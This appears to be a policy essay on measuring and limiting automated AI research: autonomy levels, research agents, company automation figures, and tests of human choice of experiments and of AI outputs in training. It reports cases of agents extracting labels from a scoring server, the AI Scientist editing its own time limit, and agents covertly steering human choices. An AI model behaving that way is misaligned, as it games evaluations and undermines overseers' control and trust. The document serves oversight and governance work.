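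Rating each function separately answers part of the criticism by replacing the single ladder with a profile. An inspector who sees a 5 for acquiring information beside a 1 for deciding knows where to ask questions. But the profile still treats the functions as independent. In the long-documents project, the researcher chooses every experiment after looking at failures that agents collected. If the agents collected mostly failures on legal contracts, the researcher will probably choose experiments about legal contracts. The 1 for deciding is accurate, but the agents have already narrowed the choice, and people's tendency to trust automated output makes the researcher less likely to notice.

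An inspector could deal with this by recording what the researcher saw before each important decision and whether any of it came from a source other than the agents. The laboratory could have the researcher read fifty randomly chosen failed conversations before choosing the experiments. This would take a few hours per project and wouldn't change the rating of 5 for acquiring information, but the researcher would have a good chance of noticing that most of the failures had nothing to do with contracts.

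## From code autocompletion to agents that run experiments

Laboratory staff use everyday software to automate their work at these levels. Most of this software falls into four kinds, which range roughly from level 1 to level 5 on Epoch AI's scale.

| Kind of tool | What the person supplies | What the AI decides | Usual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code autocompletion | The design and most of the code | How to finish a line or block | 1 |
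| Chat-assisted coding | A question, and the decision to use the answer | How to write a function or explain an error | 2 |
| Agentic coding | A goal, such as a bug to fix | Which files to edit and which commands to run | 3 or 4 |
| End-to-end research agents | A problem, and often a way to score solutions | Which experiments to run and what the results mean | 4 or 5 |

Code autocompletion predicts the next few words or lines while a person types. A researcher who has written half a training script sees a suggested continuation in grey and presses a key to accept it. This leaves almost no record of the tool's contribution, because the accepted text looks like the rest of the file and version control lists the researcher as its author.

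In chat-assisted coding, the person describes the code they want instead of starting to write it. Anthropic's staff worked this way from about 2023 to 2025, copying short snippets from a chatbot into their text editors. The chat leaves a transcript, so an inspector could find out that the AI recommended a particular setting for a training run, but not whether the researcher used it.

With agentic coding, the software can act on its own answers. It edits files, runs the code, reads the error message and tries again, so nobody has to copy text between windows. That removes a point at which a person would probably have read the code. But the agent leaves a log of its commands and a proposed change that someone can review before it is merged into the main codebase. The reviewer may also be an AI. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, and an automated Claude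 reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws.

A coding agent becomes a research agent when it uses the result of one experiment to choose the next, without a person making the choice. This boundary is blurry. Anthropic describes a case in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, which took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. Each test was a small experiment that no person chose. A rule that didn't define "experiment" would therefore cover this sort of repair work, which few people who want to ban automated AI research have in mind.

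Research agents leave the fullest record of the four. Wen and colleagues note that human researchers usually publish only what worked, while their agents logged every negative result and dead end by default, which would help an inspector. But they also suggest using the logs to train future research agents. If a laboratory did that without anyone selecting the entries, one generation's logs would directly shape the next generation of agents.

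### One product at several levels

A researcher could use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in all of these ways in a single morning. She might ask it what an error message means (level 1), then have it draft a plotting function that she rewrites (level 2). She could then ask for a program to load a new dataset and review only the finished version (level 4). Finally, she could tell it to find out why a model does badly on long documents and to try whatever fixes look promising. If she doesn't check its plans, it is choosing experiments at level 5.

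The software and the model are the same throughout, and only her instructions and the agent's permissions differ. A rule therefore has to rate each use of the product, because banning the product would take away her help with error messages and approving it would also allow the unsupervised experiments.

Companies already sort uses in this way for their own purposes. Anthropic studies what kind of work Claude Code is used for, who is doing it and whether it succeeds. OpenAI classified the output of its researchers' coding agents using Epoch AI's six categories. In January 2026, most of that output was research and infrastructure code. By August, output had grown in every category, notably technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the total.

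That last finding is only weakly reassuring because OpenAI measured tokens, the small chunks of text that language models read and write. An agent might produce 200,000 tokens of code for an experiment and 50 tokens recommending that the team run it. If the team always agreed, the agent would be setting the research direction even though planning made up 0.025% of its output. An inspector should therefore count decisions rather than tokens.

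The level of autonomy can also change within a single session when a researcher gets stuck and asks the AI what to try next. Anthropic tested how well Claude answers that question using 129 moments from real sessions in early 2026 in which a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the proposal was better than the researcher's step. The best model from November 2025 was judged better 51% of the time, and the best from April 2026 64%. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, this doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than its researchers overall. But it does give them a reason to ask more often, and each time they follow the advice, the AI makes slightly more of the decisions, even if no one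 has installed new software.

### Nine agents on one problem

The April 2026 experiment by Wen and colleagues shows in detail how research agents work. In it, a weak model supervised the training of a strong one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than they are. The weak "teacher" was an open model with about half a billion weights, and the strong "student" had about four billion. In the main task, the student learned from the teacher's unreliable labels to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Scores ran from 0, for closing none of the performance gap, to 1, for closing all of it.

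The human score of 0.23 came from two of the researchers, who spent seven days tuning four published methods. The team then gave each of nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a sandbox, or isolated computing environment. The agents also had a forum for sharing findings, a place to store code and a server that scored their attempts. They worked a total of 800 hours over five days, at a cost of about $22 per agent-hour, and reached a score of 0.97.

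One of their unusual methods checked whether the teacher's label for each example fitted the strong model's internal representation of similar examples. It trained only on the half of the examples that fitted best and scored 0.75.

The comparison with people favors the agents. Two researchers working eight hours a day for seven days would put in 112 hours, far fewer than the agents' 800, and they were tuning existing methods instead of looking for new ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which let them tune their methods to the test.

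Results on other tasks are more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, where the human baseline was about half as high. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at coding. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the more successful methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system. The gain was half a point, which could easily have been noise. They suspect they set it up badly, and a single trial is weak evidence about the other methods. Still, the agents tended to exploit peculiarities of the models and datasets they had been given.

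#### What the people contributed

People chose the problem, the models, the data and the score. They also gave each agent a different, intentionally vague starting point, such as using tools that examine a model's internals or giving some training examples more weight. Without these different starting points, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still reached almost three times the human score.

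When the researchers gave more detailed direction, prescribing a sequence of steps from proposing ideas through planning to writing code, the agents did worse than with no workflow at all. Left alone, the agents ran tests that used little compute before committing to full training. This creates a problem for anyone drafting an experiment-choice test. A laboratory that wants results has a good reason to let people set the general direction but keep them out of individual experiments, while the test would require people to be involved in those experiments.

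Anthropic says that people's only meaningful role was setting the direction, which here means choosing the problem. The agents chose every experiment, which is also part of setting the direction for the purposes of a ban. On Epoch AI's scale, the project would rate near 0 for choosing the question and 5 for choosing the experiments.

Choosing the score also gave people less control than they expected. On the mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, and it told the student to pick that answer and ignore the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see which worked. Some agents extracted the correct labels from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. The team had predicted none of this. Limiting submissions prevented it only when the limit was extremely strict, around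 ten over hundreds of hours of work.

The researchers understood the agents' methods, so they were able to catch these tricks and disqualify the results. They also found that checking a solution took far less time than inventing one. They expect such tricks to become harder to catch if developers reward agents only for results. People might then choose a sensible problem but approve a solution to a different one.

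In a follow-up project, Anthropic applied automated researchers to ten alignment failures, such as deception. The agents found a fix for each one that improved scores on the relevant benchmarks without making the model less capable. On deception, they closed 85% of the gap between the model's score and a perfect one, compared with 20% for human researchers. The best methods also worked on tests the agents hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones they had practised on. This is better evidence of transfer than the April project produced, though the agents again had a clear target in the benchmarks.

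### The AI Scientist

The AI Scientist, first released in 2024 by the Tokyo company Sakana AI, chooses its own research ideas. Different scales put it at level 2 and level 4. People gave the first version a small working program, such as one that trains a language model, and it proposed changes to it. It then searched the literature for earlier attempts, ran experiments and wrote a paper. Each paper cost about $15. In some runs, its experiments exceeded the time limit, and it tried to edit the limit instead of making its code faster.

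The 2025 version no longer needs a starting program. It tries many variants of an experiment, abandons those that fail and builds on those that do well. Sakana gave it the theme of a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. With the organisers' agreement, the company submitted three of the resulting papers to the workshop's reviewers, who knew that some submissions might be AI-generated but not which ones. One paper reported that a technique for helping networks combine familiar parts in new ways had not worked. It received an average score of 6.33 out of 10, high enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as planned.

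This is a real but modest achievement. Workshops accept a much larger share of submissions than the main conference does, and Sakana's staff judged that none of the three papers met the main conference's standard. They had also picked those three from a larger set, so the result doesn't show how good the system's typical paper is.

Sakana's staff therefore had almost no part in choosing the experiments but a large part in deciding what to do with the results. If a laboratory used the same arrangement to improve its next model, it would fail the experiment-choice test but might well pass the training-input test. An inspector would need the logs, because the finished papers would leave out most of the branches that the system abandoned.

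### Anthropic's automation index

Published experiments show what research agents can do, but not how much of a laboratory's daily work AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) rated 26% of the company's AI research and development as AI-led in August, which is level 4 on Epoch AI's scale. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 (which Anthropic calls collaboration) or above, and none was at level 5.

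The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic built the index. The company sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents. It organised them into a tree with 542 nodes, 378 of which were the most detailed task categories. Claude then investigated how staff carry out each kind of task and how much AI contributes, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

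So Claude did much of the rating of its own role. A judge from the same family as the system it rates may share that system's blind spots, and it can only use written records. Suppose a researcher rejects an agent's plan and works out a better one without writing any of this down, then types a one-line instruction. The records contain one line from a person and several hours of work by an agent, so the judge may well rate the work as AI-led. It could also give the AI too little credit if a researcher presented a chatbot's idea as her own.

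Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean summary of the index, says outside checking would need a common method across companies and validation of the judge by a third party or another company's model. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data to monitor the index and its other measurements. An evaluator could interview the people who did a random sample of the tasks and compare their accounts with Claude's ratings. That would be slow, but a few hundred interviews would be enough to reveal a large bias.

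Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes the risk as a shift from AI that collaborates to AI that leads by making consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. The 26% also doesn't show how often AI has a leading part in choosing that direction, because it combines level 4 tasks of all kinds. A level 4 rating for writing code means only that an agent wrote most of it from a general request. The rating shows AI leading the choice of direction only when the task is itself a decision about direction.

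The growth in AI-led work is more striking than its level. In February 2026, less than 1% of the work was AI-led, so a ban on level 4 research drafted that month would have affected almost nothing at Anthropic. By August, before most legislatures could have passed a complicated law, the same ban would have prohibited about a quarter of the company's research and development.

### OpenAI's success rates

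OpenAI's figures instead measure how often agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed without human help 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved complex inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Averaging these results would obscure where people are still needed and where they are likely to withdraw first. An agent that monitors runs and has permission to stop disappointing ones early is deciding which experiments the laboratory finishes, even though monitoring looks like routine work.

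In its September figures, OpenAI found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. The count includes both supplying a missing file name and telling the agent that it is running the wrong experiment, but only the second matters for the experiment-choice test. Researchers also have less time to intervene than they used to, because by mid-August the research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

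In the September analysis, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome. This probably excluded open-ended tasks more often than tasks with clear answers, such as fixing a bug. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and if they give better agents harder work, the success rate will understate how much the agents have improved.

Anthropic's 26% measures who leads the work and OpenAI's 46% measures how often the agents finish it, so the two numbers can't show which company has automated more. An agent can fail at a task it leads, or succeed at every task while a person chooses all the experiments. Toner and colleagues noted that nearly all the evidence on automated AI research comes from patchy, voluntary disclosures by the companies, so governments that want comparable figures would have to require them.

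## Testing whether humans still choose the experiments

To test whether humans still choose the experiments, an inspector needs a record of who decided what to try, because automation levels and success rates don't show this. The inspector also needs definitions of "experiment" and "choose", since a laboratory could pass under one pair of definitions and fail under another without changing how it works.

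### What counts as an experiment

A project to make the next model better at handling long documents involves decisions at four levels of detail. That goal is the agenda. One hypothesis is that the current model does badly because its training documents were too short. An experiment trains two copies of a small model, one on longer documents, and compares their scores. A setting is a number within that experiment, such as how many documents the model processes at once.

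Anthropic describes a similar progression in its employees' careers. New staff carry out tasks that others specify, experienced staff receive a goal and design the approach, and the most senior decide which problems are worth working on. People at the company still set Claude's goals but no longer need to supply its methods. A law that required only that people choose the agenda would therefore allow agents to make the decisions they have most recently taken over. It would also permit the April 2026 project on weak supervision, in which people chose the problem and agents designed every experiment.

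The single experiment is the best level for the test. If people had to choose every setting, almost no laboratory could comply, since researchers were using ordinary software to search through settings long before research agents existed. At the other extreme, Anthropic says most progress is incremental, as researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If so, a person who only sets an agenda once a quarter leaves most of the decisions that improve AI to the agents.

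A law could define an experiment as one or more runs that a laboratory carries out to answer a question about how to build its models. Under this definition, a researcher who lists 500 settings to try has chosen one experiment with 500 runs. The definition leaves out repairs, such as finding out why training jobs keep crashing.

It is harder to decide whether speeding up code counts as experimentation. Before each model release, Anthropic gives Claude a program that trains a small model and asks it to make the program faster. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Each timing run tests only how fast one version of the code is, but faster training code lets a laboratory do more research with the same chips. A drafter worried about the pace of progress should therefore count these runs as experiments.

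### What counts as choosing

A named person chooses an experiment if that person picks it over at least one real alternative before it starts, and it would not run otherwise. This definition separates four things that a laboratory might describe as human choice:

| What the person does | Does it count as choosing? |
|---|---|
| Proposes the experiment | Yes |
| Picks it from a shortlist written by an AI | Yes, if the list contains real alternatives |
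| Approves it as part of a batch | No |
| Has a chance to veto it and doesn't | No |

Suppose agents propose 50 experiments. A manager who picks ten of them has chosen which experiments to run. A manager who approves all 50, perhaps after reading every page, has consented to them but has judged only that each is good enough to run. In that case, the agents decided which experiments were the best use of limited compute, and that decision is part of setting the research direction. A manager who merely fails to object may not have seen the proposals.

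Chan and colleagues suggest survey questions that would help record the difference, including whether AI generated the options that people chose from and whether people adopted an AI's recommendation without significant changes. They designed the questions for high-stakes decisions such as launching a training run, but a laboratory could also use them for ordinary experiments. The laboratory could add them to its existing approval forms, so that researchers answer while they still remember the decision. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers may understate AI's role to protect their reputations. A ban would also give researchers a legal reason to understate it, so an inspector should compare a random sample of answers with the agents' transcripts.

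### Count and compute

The obvious measure is the share of experiments that a named person chose, weighted by the compute each one used:

human-chosen share = GPU-hours of experiments chosen by a named person ÷ GPU-hours of all experiments

A GPU-hour is an hour's use of one AI chip. Some chips are much faster than others, so the laboratory would convert its figures into hours on a standard chip, such as Nvidia's H100.

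Suppose a laboratory performs 5,000 single-run experiments in a quarter, using a million GPU-hours in total. People choose the 40 largest, which average 20,000 GPU-hours each, and agents choose the other 4,960, which average about 40. People have then chosen 0.8% of the experiments by count and 80% by compute. If the law required people to choose at least half, the laboratory would pass if experiments were weighted by compute and fail if they were counted equally.

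The count is easy to manipulate because the laboratory decides how to package its runs. If the agents bundled their 4,960 runs into ten large jobs and the laboratory reported each job as one experiment, people would have chosen 40 of the 50 experiments, or 80%, although the research would be the same. Bundling doesn't affect the compute-weighted share. Compute is also easier to check, and Wheatley quotes Anthropic calling it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

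But a laboratory can raise the compute-weighted share by making people's experiments bigger. If the 40 large runs took twice as long, the share would rise from 80% to 89%, even though agents still chose the same 4,960 experiments. Counting the final training run of the next model as an experiment would distort the figure even more. If that run used 4 million GPU-hours, the original 80% would become 96%. The law should therefore exclude runs meant mainly to produce a model for use.

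Weighting by compute also undercounts research that needs little compute. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs much less compute than training frontier models, so its share of compute is a poor guide to the effort it receives. Agents could therefore take over choosing every safety experiment with little effect on the compute-weighted share.

An inspector should therefore ask for both figures, which the laboratory could calculate from one log. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies record every job on their chips. For research jobs, the log would include the GPU-hours, the owner, the code and data, the agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents that it started in turn. The log is meant to show how much compute goes into making AI more capable, so it lacks some information this test requires. For example,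 the listed owner may be a researcher whose agent started the job while she was asleep. The log would need extra fields for who chose the experiment, when, and from which alternatives.

The inspector would also need to sample differently. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that don't advance capabilities, picked at random with odds proportional to the compute they use. If an inspector used that method on the 5,000 experiments, about 24 of the first 30 draws would be from the 40 large runs that people chose. The inspector would learn much more about what the agents were doing from a separate sample of small runs.

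### Apollo Research's measures

In November 2026, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research published a more detailed way to monitor these choices. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) defines "handoff" as the gradual delegation of AI research to agents inside the companies. Agents can take over doing the work, reviewing it, and deciding what to do. Handoff is complete when agents develop their own successors without humans directing, carrying out, reviewing or authorising any of the work.

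Companies have handed decision-making over to AI less than any other part of research. Pistillo and colleagues divide it into direction-setting, which includes choosing the experiments, and authorisation, which covers consequential decisions such as whether to start a costly training run. They propose two measures of direction-setting.

The first is the automation level of each category of research task on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5, with a flag for any line of research in which every task is AI-led (level 4 or above). The second is the resources that agents can use to pursue their own ideas without human approval. The most important of these is discretionary compute, the computing power that agents may use for experiments they choose. Others include access to training runs and to the test suites that measure a model's abilities. An agent that can plan a whole research programme can't do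 much by itself without chips to run it on. The concern is greatest when agents have both autonomy and resources, and Pistillo and colleagues say companies are moving rapidly in that direction.

The flag is necessary because the company-wide average can be high even when people choose none of the experiments in one line of research. Suppose a laboratory has twenty lines of research that use equal amounts of compute. People choose 90% of the experiments, by compute, in nineteen of them. In the twentieth, which develops practice problems for reinforcement learning, agents choose every experiment, run it and interpret the results. The company-wide share is 85.5%. If the laboratory uses those problems to train the model that will run the agents, it may already have a closed loop in that line.

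Anthropic has published its automation levels only as company-wide shares. It could probably publish more detailed figures from the same ratings, though it would have to regroup the tasks by line of research before anyone could apply the flag. Pistillo and colleagues report that California's Government Operations Agency has recommended making similar reporting mandatory.

A laboratory could easily avoid the flag in its present form. The flag applies only when every task is AI-led, so having a person write the weekly summary would turn it off. The laboratory could also merge the twentieth line with a neighbouring one in which people still make some decisions. A stricter flag would apply to any line in which no person had chosen an experiment for, say, a month, regardless of who did the other tasks.

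To make merging less useful, an inspector could ignore the laboratory's labels and look for long chains of experiments in which each result led an agent to start the next. A laboratory would find it hard to explain away a chain of 300 experiments without a human choice. Dean and Larsen's log would record which agent started each job but not which earlier result prompted it, so agents would have to record that too.

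Pistillo and colleagues propose these measures as a reporting standard for the federal government to develop, not as a ban, and they don't set a threshold. Anyone drafting a prohibition based on them would have to add one.

### Shortlists that steer the choice

A person who picks from an AI-written shortlist may have less control over the experiments than it appears from the laboratory's records. If agents think of 200 experiments and show her five, they have already rejected 195. If all five are variations on longer training documents, she can't choose to investigate whether the model's memory is at fault. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which AI agents were secretly assigned an option to favour, and people chose that option 86% of the time. Agents without such an assignment may steer people less, but they could still do it unintentionally by describing their preferred idea more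 clearly.

The simplest remedy is to show the researcher the list only after she has written down the experiment she would run. The laboratory can also add a few of the agents' rejected ideas to each list at random, without marking them. If she often prefers the rejects, the agents have been discarding ideas she would have wanted to consider. Each precaution takes at most a few minutes per list, which is practical for the 40 large runs but far too slow for the other 4,960.

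A law could also require people to come up with a minimum share of the experiments. That would protect against agents that never suggest a particular kind of idea, but researchers could meet the quota by asking a chatbot for an idea and submitting it as their own. An inspector couldn't rule this out, because autocompletion and chat leave too little evidence.

### Goals that settle nothing

A laboratory might argue that people choose its experiments indirectly by choosing the agents' goals, which is reasonable if the goals are narrow. Pistillo and colleagues contrast an agent that makes code run faster on AI chips, and can make only operational decisions about efficiency, with the automated researcher that companies hope to build. That researcher could design new kinds of model and work on the alignment of its successors, and it could influence both how a successor is trained and how the laboratory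 tests it.

If a person tells the second agent to "improve the next model", almost any experiment fits that instruction. The agent could work on long documents, persuasion or hacking and truthfully report that it was pursuing its assigned goal. An inspector can ask which of the agent's possible experiments the goal would have ruled out. If nobody can name one, the person's choice of goal did not constrain the research.

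The law could allow people to choose several experiments at once if they specify a hypothesis, a compute budget and an end date. "Find out by Friday whether longer training documents help, using no more than 2,000 GPU-hours" would qualify. The agent could then choose the details, but a person would have to decide what it investigates next. The laboratory would still get much of the benefit of delegation.

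People would still dispute whether a hypothesis was specific enough. A laboratory could also issue hundreds of hypotheses, each written by an agent and signed by a manager. Under the definition of choosing, a manager who signed all of them without picking among them would not have chosen any of the experiments.

### Small experiments that decide large ones

In the 5,000-run example, people chose the runs that used 80% of the compute. But perhaps agents had used the small runs to compare hundreds of training recipes, and each large run tested the winner. In that case, people would have had little reason to choose anything else. The compute-weighted share would still count the large runs as human choices, even though the agents' results had almost determined them.

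In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) treat activities that need little compute as negligible. This simplification is sensible for their purpose of limiting the total compute that companies spend on making AI more capable. It doesn't work for measuring who sets the direction of research, because a small experiment can determine what a company does with a large one.

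Chan and colleagues cite a comparison that shows how much a small experiment can reveal. Researchers tested the transformer, the design behind most current language models, against an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10<sup>15</sup> calculations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. A single modern chip could do either amount of calculation in a few minutes. The smaller test greatly understated the transformer's advantage, so large experiments still provide important information, but it correctly showed which design was more efficient.

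One reply is to judge a large run together with the evidence for it. Whoever chooses the run would list the smaller experiments that influenced the decision, and the run would count as human-chosen only if people had also chosen some of those experiments. For a run of 20,000 GPU-hours that rested on 500 small ones, a researcher might choose 25 of her own, including a few designed to make the favoured recipe fail, so that she had some evidence the agents hadn't selected. At 40 GPU-hours each, these would use 1,000 GPU-hours, or 5% as much compute as the large run.

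### Capping discretionary compute

The best general remedy for all three problems is to limit how much research agents can do between human decisions. In the example, agents spent 200,000 GPU-hours on experiments they had chosen. If the law capped this at 50,000 hours a quarter, they could run about 1,250 experiments of the same average size instead of 4,960. The laboratory would have to find people to choose the remaining experiments or not run them.

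The software that assigns jobs to chips could enforce the cap. Any job that no person chose would count against the agents' allowance, and once the allowance ran out, such jobs would wait. Unlike the human-chosen share, the allowance doesn't grow when people run bigger experiments. If the 40 large runs took twice as long, the agents would still have used 200,000 hours.

A drafter would need to close several loopholes:

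- Experiments that a manager approves in batches should draw on the allowance. Otherwise the laboratory could escape the cap with a weekly signature.
- The cap should cover all the laboratory's agents together, since Pistillo and colleagues want to measure the resources of any group that can coordinate. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. An allowance of ten GPU-hours for each would add up to 300,000.
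- It should apply to chips that the laboratory rents or borrows. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any limit on AI research requires verified accounts of compute, because companies could otherwise do the prohibited work on chips that nobody monitors.
- It should limit the compute that agents use for thinking as well as for experiments, or at least require the laboratory to report it. Agents with a small experimental budget could spend far more on working out which experiments to run.

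This cap on discretionary compute would allow any amount of research as long as people chose the experiments, so how far it slowed progress would depend on how quickly they could choose. In the blog version of their proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) also consider a 15% cap on the share of compute that companies devote to improving capabilities, whoever chooses the experiments. They roughly estimate that such a cap, if it began in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion, a period of extremely rapid AI-driven progress, by a year.

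A fixed cap would also become looser as agents got better at choosing experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this ability separately from coding. AI models proposed experiments on eight research problems, such as selecting training data, and a second AI, the same one every time, wrote the code and ran them. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100 chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt set the standard.

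The experts needed 2.3 times as much compute as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to get the same results (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Among leading models, this ratio had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that continued for a year, agents could do as much with 50,000 GPU-hours as today's agents could with 800,000. To keep a 50,000-hour cap equally strict, a regulator would have to halve it every quarter, to about 3,000 hours by the end of the year.

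That projection is very uncertain. The confidence interval for the doubling time runs from 1.7 to 5 months, so the gain over a year could be anywhere from about 5-fold to more than 100-fold. Jaffe and Sherburn also picked problems with quick feedback and easily checked results, which much research lacks. Their models ran one experiment at a time, so the factor measures how much sooner an agent reaches a result on the same chip. A large cluster running many experiments at once might gain less. The quality of the models' final results, compared with the experts', improved much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months.

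Even so, a legislature shouldn't fix a cap on GPU-hours in statute for years. It could direct a regulator to reset the cap every quarter, using tests of how well agents choose experiments. Each round of tests would need new problems, because laboratories could train their models on any that became public.

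## Testing whether AI outputs enter successor training without human selection

Even under a strict cap on discretionary compute, a laboratory could train its next model on data that nobody has looked at. The training-input test is meant to prevent this. An inspector checks whether an AI system's outputs were used to train its successor and who approved their use, regardless of who chose the experiments.

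### Drawing the graph

An inspector can draw a laboratory's development process as a diagram. Its points are models, their outputs, human decisions and training runs, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first fed into the second. The loop is closed if any path leads from a model's outputs to its successor's weights without passing through a human decision.

Suppose a laboratory is training its next model to handle long documents, and the current model both writes the practice questions and grades the answers. The graph has two paths:

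- current model → practice questions → researcher selects → training run → next model
- current model → grades → training run → next model

The second path closes the loop, no matter how carefully the researcher works on the first. For a larger graph, the inspector can remove every human decision and check whether any path still leads from the outputs to the new weights. Software can do this quickly, but getting an accurate graph is much harder because it requires a way to trace AI outputs into training data.

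The definition also needs to limit what counts as a human decision. Somebody nearly always approves the start of a large training run, and every path passes through that run, so if this approval counted, almost no loop would be closed. The decision should therefore concern particular inputs, and a named person should have been able to exclude them without stopping the run.

*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that would fail this test. It makes language models harder to trick into giving harmful answers. In each round, software attacks the current model and collects the attacks that worked. An automated researcher then tries combinations of attack data, training methods, data mixtures and settings. An automatic gate rejects any new version that follows instructions noticeably worse or refuses too many harmless requests. The safest remaining version becomes the next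 round's starting model. Across four models, the average success rate of one kind of attack not used in training fell from 86% to 31%.

People designed the gate and fixed the search procedure beforehand, but the rounds run without human action. On the graph, these people have arrows pointing to the gate but are not on the path, so removing them leaves the path intact. A drafter may not want to prohibit a system that makes models safer, but an exemption for safety research would be hard to confine because a laboratory could replace the safety score with a coding score and keep the rest of the loop.

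### Five routes to the weights

AI output can reach a successor by at least five routes. Chen and colleagues' survey of 1,250 papers includes an example of each.

| Route | What the AI supplies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Text for the successor to imitate | STaR, in which a model writes out its reasoning and trains on the attempts that reached the right answer |
| Reward signals | Scores for the successor's attempts | Self-Rewarding Language Models, in which one model both answers and grades |
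| Training environments | Practice problems and the tests that go with them | R-Zero, in which one copy of a model sets problems that another copy can only just solve |
| Filters | Verdicts on which examples to keep | Self-Verified Distillation, in which a model checks its own solutions before training on them |
| Training code and recipes | Algorithms, settings and data mixtures | POISE, which discovers new algorithms for training language models |

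An inspector who only searched the training documents for AI-written text would miss most of these routes. A reward signal is a number, and a new training algorithm adds no text. A laboratory could truthfully report that people wrote every document in its training set even if a model had chosen which tenth of the available documents to use.

An AI system has already run a whole development loop through the recipe route. Chen and colleagues describe A-Evolve-Training, which ran the post-training of a model with 30 billion weights for four rounds over several weeks, with no human in the loop. It proposed changes to the data and recipe, launched the runs and kept what worked. The result placed 8th of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard. Partway through, the system detected that its internal score was reaching record highs while its external results stayed flat, and it began treating high internal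 scores as a warning. People set the objective and the range of options but did not select what went into the weights.

### Items, datasets and filters

"Human selection" can mean three things. In item-level selection, a person looks at each training example and admits or rejects it. In dataset-level selection, a person admits or rejects a finished collection, usually after reading a sample. In filter-level selection, a person approves the program or written instruction that admits examples. That program or instruction may then admit examples that did not exist when the person approved it.

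Someone who selects items or datasets directly chooses which AI outputs are used to train the weights, while someone who approves a filter, like the designers of ReSI's gate, leaves that selection to the filter. A law that accepted filter-level selection would therefore have to state that an approved filter counts as a human decision and specify when the approval lapses. If the laboratory replaces the model that writes the examples, the old filter will be sorting text that nobody has tested it on.

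Suppose a model writes two million training examples and a filter admits nearly all of them. Reading all two million at a minute each would take more than 33,000 hours, or about 17 years of one person's work. Instead, a researcher spends about a week reading 2,000 of the admitted examples, chosen at random, before approving the filter.

Each example then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in the sample. If 1% of the two million are bad, about 20 bad ones should appear among the 2,000, and the researcher will almost certainly see some. But if only 20 in the whole set are bad, the chance that the sample contains any of them is

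1 − 0.999<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.02

or about 2%. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the researcher would have to read about 278,000 examples, which would take more than two years. Even a perfectly clean sample of 2,000 is less reassuring than it looks, because the full set could easily contain a couple of thousand bad examples.

Twenty wrong answers among two million probably do little harm, but twenty examples that all teach the model to react to the same rare phrase could matter more. Random sampling is a poor way to find such examples.

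The researcher should also read some of the rejected examples. If the filter removes nearly every answer in which the model admits that it doesn't know something, each of the 2,000 accepted examples may look fine, but the successor could still learn never to admit ignorance. Reading a few hundred rejected examples would probably reveal the pattern.

### Applying the test to current practice

According to Pistillo and colleagues, AI systems at frontier companies already generate and filter pretraining data and supply reward signals in post-training. People see very little of this output. For comparison, Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and staff read about 50. Those staff are looking for harmful behavior, not selecting training data, but the figures give a rough idea of how much a company's staff can read.

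A rule that required a person to select each AI output used in training would forbid the way leading companies now train their models. If the rule required a person only to write or approve the filters that select those outputs, it would permit nearly all of this training, because people have already done that for most of the filters or could do it in an afternoon.

Published research shows the same pattern. Chen and colleagues place nearly all the work they surveyed in the middle grade of loop closure, which is roughly filter-level selection. However, their survey is a limited guide to the industry because one person classified the papers and it covers only a sample of what companies choose to publish. It could easily miss the most closed loops.

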